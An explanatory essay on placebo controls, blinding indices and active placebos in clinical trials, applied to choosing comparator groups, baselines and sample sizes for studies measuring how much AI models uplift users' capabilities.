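The individual practitioner did matter. Patients of the most successful of the three practitioners reported 10.9 mm less pain than those of the least successful, whereas pain scores differed by only 2.7 mm between real and sham needles. The most successful practitioner was the trial's principal investigator, and interviewees called him "Doctor". His authority may have helped, but a comparison of three people can't establish that. Because results can differ this much between practitioners, each should treat patients in both groups. If one had given mostly real acupuncture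 and another mostly sham, the difference between them could have looked like an effect of the needles.

### Why belief and benefit go together

Patients who expect more from acupuncture often report more improvement. Researchers pooled four trials with 864 patients who had migraine, tension-type headache, back pain or knee osteoarthritis, and counted patients as responders if their main symptom measure improved by at least half. Patients with higher personal expectations before treatment had about twice the odds of responding (odds ratio 2.03, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.26). The odds ratio was 2.35 (1.68 to 3.30) for patients who, after three sessions, were confident that they would benefit.

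Patients' guesses about their group can also predict pain better than the group itself. *Is Acupuncture Analgesia an Expectancy Effect?* (Bausell, Lao and colleagues, 2005) examined two trials of acupuncture after dental surgery. Real acupuncture was not significantly better than placebo in either trial, but in both, patients who believed they had received real acupuncture reported significantly less pain than those who believed they had not. *Specifying the nonspecific components of acupuncture analgesia* reports the same pattern in a trial of 101 dental patients, which used needles designed to blind practitioners as well as patients. The pain these patients expected accounted for up to 69.8% of the variation in the pain they reported.

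These correlations do not prove that belief relieved the pain, because relief can also lead patients to believe they had the real treatment. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who all receive a sham that does nothing, 40 get better anyway, and 30 of them conclude that they had the real treatment. Of the 60 who don't get better, only 15 think so. Among the 45 believers, 67% have improved, compared with 18% of the 55 others, even though belief caused none of the improvement.

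White and colleagues heard in their interviews that patients who felt better became more confident that their needles were real, and that patients who became more confident grew surer that they felt better. Patients who doubted their treatment also hesitated to record an improvement. Belief may therefore have changed how patients reported their pain as well as the pain itself.

Asking about expectations before treatment rules out reverse causation, but not other explanations. People who have benefited from acupuncture before will probably expect more from it and may also be more likely to benefit again. Optimists may rate both their prospects and their progress more highly. In the dental trial, patients were asked before treatment and again halfway through how much pain they expected, and expected pain accounted for progressively more of the variation. The same pattern would appear if patients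 based their later forecasts on how they already felt.

Expectations do not always correlate with outcomes. *The relationship between patient and practitioner expectations and preferences and clinical outcomes*, an analysis of a trial of exercise and acupuncture for knee osteoarthritis, found no clear link between expectations and pain reduction. According to *Does patient's expectation benefit acupuncture treatment?*, systematic reviews published in 2012 and 2015 found an apparent relationship but reached no firm conclusion.

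Researchers can get better evidence by randomising what participants know. Some trials have randomly assigned participants to be blinded or unblinded. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* reports that such trials show larger treatment effects among the unblinded participants, although comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded trials have given mixed results. The trial of warm and brisk practitioners also randomised part of what patients were led to expect, but it did not vary this separately from the time and attention they received.

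### Bang's blinding index

Researchers can check blinding by asking participants which treatment they think they received. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed a way to score the answers separately for each arm, meaning each group in the trial:

Blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / everyone in the arm

The denominator includes people who answer "don't know". The index is +1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses incorrectly and 0 if correct and incorrect guesses are equal in number.

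Here is an invented trial with 100 people in each arm.

| Arm | Guess real | Guess sham | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real treatment | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 = +0.4 |
| Sham | 50 | 30 | 20 | (30 − 50) / 100 = −0.2 |

In the acupuncture trials analysed in *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, most patients who made a guess thought they had the real treatment, whichever arm they were in. The paper applies a common rule that treats a blinding index of 0.2 or more as unblinded and one of −0.2 or less as opposite guessing. By that rule, patients in the real arm were unblinded and patients in the sham arm tended to guess wrong. A hopeful patient who would say "real" in either arm is counted as guessing correctly in the real arm and incorrectly in the sham arm.

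If blinding were perfect, the two arms would produce the same mix of guesses apart from chance. Their indices would then add up to zero, as +0.3 and −0.3 do. In the invented trial they add up to +0.2, because ten more people guessed "real" in the real arm than in the sham arm, and ten more guessed "sham" in the sham arm than in the real arm. So patients may have learned something about their allocation, but much less than one would infer from the real arm's +0.4 alone. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the sum runs from about −0.03 to 0.43, so the difference could be due to chance.

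*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives an extreme example from a Chinese acupuncture trial. All 42 patients in the real arm guessed that they had real acupuncture, which gives a blinding index of +1. So did 19 of the 21 patients in the sham arm, for an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone in both arms believed they had real acupuncture, so the first index alone would wrongly suggest that blinding had failed completely.

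Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also include a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either AI or a sonographer, the technician who performs ultrasound scans. The cardiologists could hardly tell which interpretations came from the AI. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, and more than 40% of the answers were "don't know".

The fixed cut-offs are less trustworthy than the full table of guesses. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that well-blinded people will guess each treatment equally often, which people who believe in a treatment, or in their own luck, have no reason to do. Adding the indices avoids this problem in a trial with two equally likely assignments, but comparing the two rows of guesses is just as informative.

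The guesses from Bausell and colleagues' dental patients resemble the invented example. Kolahi, Bang and Park's *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* reports indices of +0.39 for real acupuncture and −0.11 for placebo. In the real acupuncture group, 43% of patients guessed "real" and 4% guessed "placebo". In the placebo group, 30.5% guessed "real" and 19.5% guessed "placebo". These differences are too large to put down to chance, so patients did have some clue about which treatment they received. Even so, real acupuncture did not relieve pain significantly better than placebo, so imperfect blinding doesn't always create an apparent effect.

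### Sackett's objection to late guesses

The epidemiologist David Sackett objected that a guess at the end of a trial about which treatment a patient received may reflect how well the patient has done. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes his example, a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective, so the doctors' guesses were related to the patients' treatment even though nobody had leaked the allocation.

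The same problem can make good blinding look bad when a treatment works, because more people improve in the real arm and some of them correctly infer that they had the real treatment. In the invented trial, the ten extra people who guessed "real" might have noticed something about the needles, or they might have been in less pain.

In Kaptchuk and colleagues' trial, two groups of patients received the same sham acupuncture but came to differ in how many believed it was genuine. After three weeks, 76% of patients with a brisk practitioner and 84% of those with a warm one thought it was genuine. At six weeks, the figures were 56% and 84%. Patients of the brisk practitioners may have lost faith because they felt less benefit or because the practitioner was unconvincing, and we can't tell which from their guesses alone.

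The 2010 version of the CONSORT guideline dropped its request for researchers to report tests of blinding. Few researchers had been reporting them. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) cites two reviews in which 2% and 8% of blinded trials had tested their blinding.

Webster and colleagues think CONSORT gave up too much. They argue that even mistaken beliefs could bias the results if they differ between groups, so researchers should want to know about them. Their argument is right for outcomes that people rate after forming the belief. It is less persuasive for strokes, because a doctor's guess made after a stroke can't have caused it.

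Researchers can learn more by asking patients to explain their guesses about which treatment they received. Webster and colleagues contrast a patient who recognises an antidepressant because her mouth is dry, and then feels better, with one who infers that she had the drug because she already feels better. In the first case, the side effect revealed the treatment and may be producing an expectancy effect, whereas in the second, the improvement led to the guess. Patients may not know their own reasons, but the timing of a guess can help researchers infer them. A dry mouth may appear within days, whereas antidepressants usually take weeks to improve mood, so a guess in the first week is more likely to depend on side effects.

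Kolahi and colleagues recommend one cautious check of blinding early in the trial and another at the end, since asking many times could make participants suspicious. They also suggest that volunteers outside the trial try to tell the treatments apart before it begins, when recovery can't influence their guesses.

When blinding fails, analysing only the people who guessed wrong or didn't know their treatment can hide a real effect. In a trial of vitamin C for colds that Webster and colleagues describe, participants could tell the sour vitamin from the sweet placebo. Vitamin C seemed to help overall, but not among participants who had stayed blinded. The difference in taste could plausibly explain the whole apparent effect. However, if some people guessed correctly because their colds cleared up quickly, excluding them would have removed the people the vitamin had helped.

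### Drugs that reveal themselves

Functional unblinding occurs when participants work out their group from the effects of the treatment. It can happen even if the real and placebo tablets look identical. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* discusses the problem for cannabis, whose users may notice distorted thinking or find everything funny.

An active placebo is meant to remove such clues. In some trials of older antidepressants, researchers gave the control group atropine, which dries the mouth as those drugs do but is not a treatment for depression. Atropine would mimic the side effects of duloxetine, a newer antidepressant, less completely. The review protocol *Duloxetine versus 'active' placebo, placebo or no intervention for major depressive disorder* lists nausea, dry mouth and dizziness among the effects an active placebo would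 need to mimic.

Niacin, a vitamin that doctors have prescribed for cholesterol, makes the skin flush. Applied Clinical Trials (2015) describes trials in which researchers put a small amount of niacin in the placebo. In one, 30% of patients taking the full treatment flushed, as did 23% of the comparison group. In another trial, with no niacin in the placebo, the rates were 69.2% and 12.7%. If the groups were equal in size, flushing would raise a patient's probability of being on the drug from 50% to about 84% in the trial without niacin in the placebo, but only to 57% in the trial with it.

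Psychedelic trials are much harder to blind. Someone who takes a full dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, will usually notice a profound change in perception, and so will the therapist in the room. Some researchers have used niacin as a placebo, which makes the face warm and flushed but does not produce hours of altered consciousness. Others have given the control group a very low dose of the psychedelic. This may still be too weak to convince participants that they received the full dose, and if it has any therapeutic effect, the trial will underestimate the full dose's effect.

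Unblinding can seriously bias results when patients rate their own depression. Hope may improve the ratings of patients who realise they have received the drug, and disappointment may worsen the ratings of those who realise they have not.

### Do active placebos change the results?

If side effects exaggerate the benefits of drugs by unblinding patients, people should do better on active placebos than on ordinary ones. Researchers led by David Laursen looked for this difference in 21 trials that randomised a total of 1,462 participants between the two kinds of placebo. Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* reports that active placebos had an advantage of 0.08 standard deviations on outcomes that participants rated, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 in their favour to 0.04 against them.

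That range includes both no effect and an effect about as large as acupuncture's average advantage over sham needles. In the five trials with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage of active placebos was 0.24 standard deviations (0.13 to 0.34). These trials would ordinarily deserve the most weight, but they were not typical clinical trials, so their results may not apply to ordinary patients.

The odds of harms were about three times as high with active placebos as with ordinary ones. But side effects must resemble the drug's to conceal who received it, and the researchers found no significant association between how well the active placebos mimicked the drug's side effects and the results. They could not determine whether active placebos make no difference or the available trials were too small and too unusual to measure one.

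The team's later paper, *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues), used a much larger set of trials. It compared drug trials that used ordinary placebos with separate drug trials that used active ones. The main analysis included 727 trials from 64 meta-analyses. The team divided the odds ratio for benefit in trials with ordinary placebos by the odds ratio in trials with active placebos, so a result below 1 would mean that ordinary placebos made drugs look better. The average was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.24.

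This is little evidence of a general bias, but large biases in opposite directions may cancel out in the average. The predicted ratio for a new group of comparable trials ranged from 0.33 to 2.92. Trials that use different placebos may also differ in their patients, doses and quality, a problem that the 21 trials comparing the placebos directly did not have. Nobody has yet shown for which drugs an active placebo is worth the extra effort, but the case for one is strongest when the drug has obvious side effects and patients rate the outcome themselves.

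### Effects on ratings and effects on the body

In *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche examined trials that randomised patients to a placebo or no treatment. They concluded that placebos do not generally have important clinical effects. Placebos had modest effects on outcomes reported by patients, especially pain, and smaller effects on outcomes recorded by observers.

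One explanation is that placebos change how people feel without changing the disease. Another is that treated patients report more improvement than they feel, perhaps out of politeness, while untreated patients have no reason to do so because they know they got nothing. The illnesses that observers assess may also differ from those that patients rate, in which case the contrast would come from the illnesses rather than from who reports the outcome.

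The asthma experiment, in which patients reported relief after placebos that did not improve their lung function, rules out the last explanation, because researchers took both measurements from the same 40 patients during the same episodes. The remaining possibilities are that the placebos made breathing feel easier, that they changed only the answers patients gave, or some of each.

Critics of the sceptical conclusion object that an average over all placebos hides the stronger ones. *Expectancy after the first treatment and response to acupuncture* notes that a Cochrane review of placebos found larger improvements with physical placebos than with pills. Averages also depend on which trials include an untreated group. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) analysed 37 trials with active, placebo and untreated groups, and only five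 of those trials tested drugs.

A second reply is that whether an effect is small depends on what it is compared with. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* (Howick, Friedemann and colleagues, 2013) compared the advantage of treatment over placebo with the advantage of placebo over no treatment in the same trials. For chronic pain, sham acupuncture outperforms no acupuncture by about twice as much as real acupuncture outperforms sham. If the larger difference is too small to matter, so is the smaller one. But the larger difference is more exposed to biased reporting, because the untreated patients know they are untreated.

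*Healing in a Social Context*, by contrast, says there is convincing evidence that placebos affect physiology as well as symptoms. A change in the brain's response to pain would support the view that patients really feel better, but would not show that an inflamed joint or a narrowed airway had improved. Kaptchuk and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether their irritable bowel patients had changed biologically or were just paying less attention to their symptoms. They also could not separate the effect of being observed from biased reporting. They suggested that following some waiting-list patients without their knowledge could help investigate this, but thought it would be too difficult, both practically and ethically.

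## Choosing the comparator

People who disagree about a control group often disagree about the purpose of the study, an expert panel for the US National Institutes of Health concluded in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019). The panel observes that people often settle these disputes by switching comparators, and the trial may then no longer answer its original question. It recommends choosing the comparator that best serves the trial's main purpose and only then looking for ethical or practical barriers. If no comparator that fits the purpose is feasible, it recommends reconsidering whether to run the trial.

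For an AI study, this advice comes down to four steps:

1. Name the decision that the result will inform.
2. Write the estimand, which is the exact difference the study sets out to estimate: which treatment, against what, for whom, on which outcome.
3. List what the people in question would use if they did not have this AI.
4. Pick the arms from that list.

The first step requires a specific decision, such as whether to release a model with its present safeguards, or whether the government should spend more on biosecurity now that novices have chatbots. "How dangerous is this model?" is too vague. The release decision concerns one model in a world that already has others, whereas the spending decision concerns all of them together.

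*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift should be defined using an explicit risk model, an account of who might cause harm and how. It also suggests adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples or missing reagents, that the control group might struggle to diagnose without AI. These obstacles will tend to widen the gap between the groups, so they belong in a study only if the people in the risk model would face them too.

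An estimand for the release decision might be the difference in mean score on a laboratory planning test between two groups of similar biology students. Both groups have the internet for a week, but one also has the new model and the other has the best free model. Every part of this definition affects the result, including the word "have", which covers students who never open the chatbot, while "use" would exclude them.

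For the third step, the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested describing the technology or way of working that the AI displaces. Researchers can ask office workers what they use now, or watch them work, but they can't recruit would-be attackers, so they have to infer an attacker's alternatives from the risk model.

Researchers should give the control group everything the treatment group has except the AI under test. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn against bundling AI with a better interface or extra training, since either could produce the gain by itself.

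### What each comparator measures

Giving the control group no help measures the combined effect of the AI and everything it replaces. This suits a closed task such as an exam, but nearly everyone who might use a chatbot also has a search engine. Control conditions that all seem to offer "no help" can also produce different results. Freedland and colleagues cite pooled analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people on waiting lists improved less than people assigned to no treatment. Kelly and colleagues suggest offering the control group AI access after the study, which is fair to participants. But if participants know about the offer beforehand, they are on a waiting list, and some may put off making an effort until they get the AI.

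An internet-only control group, which may use search engines and websites but no AI models, shows what AI adds to ordinary research skills. This condition has become harder to create. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now incorporate AI and that AI has written some of the web pages they find. It also notes that Anthropic has specified "2023 level online resources" for its control group. Researchers can block search engines' AI features to approximate an older internet, or leave them on and measure what a chatbot adds to search as it is today. Both are legitimate, but readers can't tell which was used if a report lists only "internet access".

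Comparing a new model with an earlier one from the same developer shows what the new version adds for people who already had the old one, while comparing it with the best freely available model shows what it adds for everyone else. The two results differ whenever a competitor is ahead of the developer's earlier model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that companies may misjudge a rival's model if they rely on public claims about it. Giving the rival's model to a control group partly solves this problem because researchers can observe what people achieve with it, but they still don't learn how well its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

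A human expert is the right comparator when people would otherwise hire or consult one. A company considering replacing its helpdesk with a chatbot needs to compare the chatbot with the helpdesk, not with a search engine. A terrorist planning an attack may have no realistic way to get expert help, so a chatbot could be dangerous even if it is worse than an expert tutor.

Comparing a chatbot with static text that has the same content isolates what conversation adds. The content is hard to match because a chatbot adapts its answers to each person. One solution is to give each control participant the AI's side of another participant's conversation. Both groups then receive equally detailed material, but only the chatbot group can steer it. The control text may read oddly, though, because it answers questions its reader never asked.

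A sham AI keeps the chat window, the waiting and the attention but removes the supposed active ingredient, to test whether that ingredient explains the AI's effect. A sham is rarely enough by itself, because an AI could barely beat its sham and still help people far more than the tools they use now, as in the efficacy paradox seen in the acupuncture trials.

### Matching comparators to decisions

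| Decision or question | Comparator | What the difference means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a new model | Internet plus the best model that the relevant people can already get | What this release adds | The combined effect of all releases so far |
| How much total risk AI has added | Internet without AI | What AI adds to older tools | How much any one release contributed |
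| How AI will affect jobs | The tools that workers in that job use now, including any AI | What adopting the new system would change | Gains that come with practice or reorganised work |
| What conversation adds | Static text with the same content | The effect of being able to ask and reply | The overall effect of the AI |

In the first row, what an attacker can "already get" excludes a powerful older model whose safeguards reliably block dangerous requests, but includes a weaker model that anyone can download.

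The third row is only a starting point for a forecast. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that people conflate how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. A short trial measures current performance. To estimate later performance, researchers could train participants beforehand or run the trial for longer.

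Researchers who need to inform more than one decision can include several comparators in the same trial. Later sections describe a multi-arm trial by Anthropic and a study in which the research organisation METR compared two models.

### Total and marginal uplift

Suppose researchers randomly assign novices to four groups and give everyone the same test, marked out of 100. These scores are invented.

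| Group | Mean score | New model's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 21 |
| Internet only | 50 | 11 |
| Internet and older model | 58 | 3 |
| Internet and new model | 61 | – |

The new model's effect is 21, 11 or 3 points, depending on the comparator. Calling all 21 points "uplift from the new model" would be misleading, because 10 come from the internet and 8 from the older model.

The 11 points are the total uplift from AI, the gain over what people could do without any AI. The 3 points are the marginal uplift, the gain from the new system over tools already available, including earlier AI systems. Neither figure measures what Williams and colleagues call absolute risk, the total amount of risk that exists. Some novices would do well on this test with a search engine alone, and a difference between groups doesn't include the risk they pose.

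The marginal figure describes the effect of a release only if the older model will remain available anyway. A developer that controls access to the older model could withdraw it, and would then be choosing between 50 and 61. If people have already downloaded the older model, the developer can't take it back, and withholding the new one prevents only the last 3 points.

A small difference in means can still matter for harms that require exceptional performance. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and only people who score above 80 could complete a dangerous project. About 2.3% of the internet-only group would pass that mark, compared with 7.1% of those with the older model and 10.3% of those with the new one. The new model's 3-point gain over the older one raises the number of people who pass by 44%. A developer worried about rare successes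 should use passing the threshold as the outcome in its estimand.

### The moving baseline

Paskov and colleagues use "control" for the comparison group within a study and "baseline" for the reference point for comparing uplift between studies or over time. In the example, the group with the older model is a control. If the developer judges every release by its gain over the previous model, the previous model is also the baseline, which changes with each release.

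Suppose four more models follow, each adding 3 points, so that novices with the last one score 73. The developer's rule is to strengthen its safeguards whenever a model raises novices' scores by at least 5 points over its predecessor. None of the five new models triggers the rule, yet novices have gone from 8 points above the internet-only group to 23 above it. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in what people can do.

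*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the same warning about AI developers' safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. Someone comparing two companies' claims of low marginal risk may therefore be comparing figures measured against different baselines, such as 11 points and 3 points.

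A fixed old baseline has the opposite fault of overstating what a new model adds. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, defined high biological capability by the help a model gives novices relative to the tools available in 2021. By such a standard, the new model in the example adds 11 points, although 8 of them were available before its release. A developer that blocked the release because of the 11 points would overestimate what it had prevented. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that fixed standards are consistent but could handicap development if other companies proceed with weaker safeguards. It also warns that comparing each model with the current state of the market may lead to "risk creep", and it considers the choice between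 the two approaches unresolved.

Companies can combine the two approaches. The same OpenAI framework let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred in some form to risk relative to competitors' models. They object that matching a careless competitor leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For example, the risk must not grow with the number of users, and people must not be able to do more harm by combining two models than by using either alone. Researchers can test the second condition by letting the treatment group use the older model alongside the new one, as real users could.

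The best policy is to report both marginal and total uplift, with a control group for each. Measuring the total directly is much more precise than adding up the marginal results of successive studies. With 100 people per arm, the standard error of a difference is √(2/100), or 0.14 standard deviations. If five independent studies each measure one release, the standard error of the sum is √5 times larger, or 0.32. In points, the developer would estimate the cumulative gain as 15, give or take 9. One study of the same size comparing the last model directly with the starting point would estimate it give or take about 4 points. That study requires the starting point to still be available, so developers would need to keep old models accessible to researchers, and someone would need to preserve a usable version of the older internet.

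### When expectation is part of the treatment

An estimate of what access to an AI does should include the effect of participants' expectations, but that effect confounds an estimate of what the model itself can do. It also confounds a study of access if the people affected by the decision the study informs wouldn't share those expectations, or if the expectations will fade long before the decision's consequences do.

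An employer considering a year's subscription to an AI tool should mostly leave the effect of her employees' expectations in the measured gain, because they will also know what they are using after she subscribes. But some of the gain in a short trial may come from the excitement of the first week, and she would be paying for the whole year. She could run the trial for longer and give more weight to the later weeks.

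When the comparator is an older model, researchers can estimate the new model's advantage both with and without participants knowing which model they have. Both groups use a chatbot, so researchers can give them the same interface and hide the version. Suppose the advantage is 3 points when participants know the version and 2 when they don't. The 3-point estimate is the better guide to the effect of a release, because real users will have heard the publicity, while the 2-point estimate better measures the model's improvement. Participants may still recognise a model from its style or speed, in which case even the 2-point estimate would include some effect of their expectations.

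Participants' expectations always complicate comparisons between studies from different years. People may have expected much more or less of chatbots in 2023 than in 2026, and that difference alone could explain a change in measured uplift.

### What a stricter comparator costs

The better the control group's tools, the smaller the difference to detect and the more participants a study needs. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the sample size formula from the acupuncture trials simplifies to about

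n = 15.7 / d²

people per arm, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. Halving the difference quadruples the sample.

In the invented example, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the costs are as follows.

| Control group | Expected difference | d | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 21 points | 1.40 | 9 |
| Internet only | 11 points | 0.73 | 30 |
| Internet and older model | 3 points | 0.20 | 393 |

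(The formula is slightly optimistic for very small groups. Rounding makes the last figure one higher than the 392 given earlier.)

MacPherson and colleagues draw the same lesson from acupuncture, advising larger samples when a trial specifies the control group's care in detail. With their estimates, a trial would need 52 patients per arm against routine care and 187 against a specified programme.

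The 16 AI studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal arms has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations, or 8 points in the example. It would probably detect the new model's advantage over the internet, but it would miss the 3-point advantage over the older model about four times in five. Its 95% confidence interval would extend almost 6 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with the true 3-point advantage. If a developer reports "no significant uplift over our previous model" from a study this small, that is very weak evidence that the new model provides no additional uplift.

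Kelly and colleagues recommend using a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better guide. The stricter level raises the constant in the formula from 15.7 to about 26.6, so a study would need 296 people per arm for d = 0.3, up from 175. They want to avoid false positives in a young field, which makes sense for claims about productivity. In a safety study, missing a real danger may be the worse error, and a stricter level makes that error more likely when the number of participants is fixed.

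A cheaper strategy is to start with an easier comparison. Medical researchers often test new treatments against weak comparators first, to avoid discarding a promising treatment too soon, and against stronger ones later. A developer could likewise test a model against the internet alone and add a group with an older model only if the first test finds a gain. If a reasonably large study rules out all but a trivial gain over the internet alone, a meaningful gain over the internet plus an older model is unlikely. Such a gain is still possible if the older model misleads people, because the control group would then do worse than with the internet alone.

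Freedland and colleagues say it is misguided to equate a demanding comparator with rigour. If a government wants to know AI's total effect, a trial that compares a new model with last year's will not help, however many people take part.

### Where the acupuncture comparison fails

As noted earlier, AI studies differ from acupuncture studies in that many of their outcomes don't depend on what participants report (though workers' estimates of the time they saved do), and control participants can easily get AI for themselves. Researchers can also read what an AI produces, whereas nobody could look at a sham needle and determine how much of acupuncture's specific effect it delivered. When the control is a weaker chatbot, researchers can count in the transcripts how many steps of a task it explained correctly. That doesn't prove which words helped, but it gives them evidence acupuncture researchers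 never had about how active the control was. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees emphasised how rich these logs are.

Contamination, in which members of the control group obtain the treatment, usually shrinks the measured effect. In the invented example, if a fifth of the internet-only group secretly used the older model and scored 58 on average, the group's mean would rise from 50 to 51.6 and the measured effect would fall from 11 points to 9.4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that performance bonuses, which researchers may offer to make participants try as hard as a real attacker would, also give the control group a reason to cheat.

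Finally, AI changes from month to month. Acupuncture researchers could pool trials from different years because the needles were much alike, but an AI model can change during a single trial. One interviewee said that the same model had started refusing many more requests after an update. If an update reaches everyone in the treatment group at once, the comparison may remain fair, but the estimate describes a changing system. If it reaches only some participants, they no longer all receive the same treatment.

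The comparator can change during a trial too. If the free chatbot in the control arm improves halfway through, the new model's measured advantage will shrink even though the new model has not changed. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the versions in both arms, but the longer the trial lasts, the more likely the control group is to be using a model that people outside the study have already replaced.

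## Building a sham or weaker AI as a placebo

A sham AI is worth building only if people act or answer differently when they believe an AI is helping them. Several teams have tested this by promising participants AI help and then providing none. These experiments compare a sham with nothing, so they measure the effect of belief. Human-computer interaction researchers have rarely compared a sham with a working system. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, searched a large computing library and found 27 relevant publications about placebos, only four of which used a placebo as a control.

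### Experiments with imaginary AI help

Kosch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles by unscrambling letters. In their first experiment, with 369 recruits, they told one group to expect no assistance. They told another that a system would make the puzzles easier after errors and harder after correct answers. They told a third that an AI would watch them through their webcam, read their stress from heart rate and facial expressions, and choose puzzles to suit. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

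Many recruits failed questions about the instructions, which left 255 people to analyse. Those who believed in the error-based system expected to do better than those without assistance did, but the webcam group's expectations were not significantly higher than the unassisted group's. Neither description detectably changed performance. People solved 71.1% of the puzzles with the error-based system, 67.6% with the webcam AI and 70.6% with no assistance.

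In the second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still believed they had done better with it. They solved 61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the AI to 6 points better, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

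People who expected to solve more puzzles tended to solve more. The correlation was 0.25 in the first experiment, where the obvious explanation is that people who are good at word puzzles know it. The second experiment compared each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability, and still found a correlation of 0.28 between how much better people expected to do with the AI and how much better they did. But participants made their second forecast after finishing the first set of puzzles, so those who did the AI set second may have both expected more and done better because they had practised. The researchers randomised only the descriptions, which raised expectations but did not detectably change performance.

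These participants had not used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They would have known AI mainly from voice assistants and recommendation systems.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found a change in performance after trying to make some participants expect an AI to hinder them. Participants saw a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second, then chose which of two letters it had been. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI read their stress and adjust the pace. About half of the 64 people analysed read that the AI had previously improved performance. The rest read that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable. Everyone did the task both with the AI supposedly on and with it off.

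Participants averaged 604 milliseconds per response and 90.07% accuracy with the fake AI "on", compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35% with it "off". The description they had read of the AI made no detectable difference, so even a fake AI described as harmful seems to have helped a little. The gain was very small. Responses were 7 milliseconds faster with the AI "on", while practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

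It is also unclear whether belief in the AI produced the gain. Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in it, and the effect did not vary with reported belief. The researchers asked about belief after revealing the deception, so hindsight may have affected the answers. An on-screen notice that an AI was active could also have made people concentrate harder. Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain the result, because people who read the negative description improved too. But someone testing a new AI system may assume that its makers hope it works, even after reading a negative description.

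In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description and made forecasts without doing the task. Those who could continue without understanding the description expected the AI to add about 20 correct answers out of 200. Those who had to pass a comprehension check expected it to add about 3, though they still thought it would make them faster. So some of the optimism came from people who had not understood the description. The paper appeared ten months after ChatGPT's release, and many participants already had strong views about AI. One wrote that "AI models enhance our performances".

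Belief might also change the risks people take. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted participants with caps that record brain activity and told them that an AI would use the signals to play inaudible sounds that sharpen the mind. Participants then played a card game in which each extra card could win a few points or lose many. The 27 people analysed expected to score 480 points with the sounds and 347 without. On average they did not take detectably more risks when they thought the sounds were on, but those who expected the largest gains did. Expectations were not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence that expecting a gain makes people bolder. The team submitted the paper in January 2023, so participants could have had little experience with ChatGPT.

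None of these shams let participants choose how much to use the AI, and with a chatbot, belief could matter most by affecting that choice. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave people a real chatbot and varied what they said about its motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked for about half an hour with a mental health companion. The researchers told each person that it cared about them, had no motives, or was out to manipulate them. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

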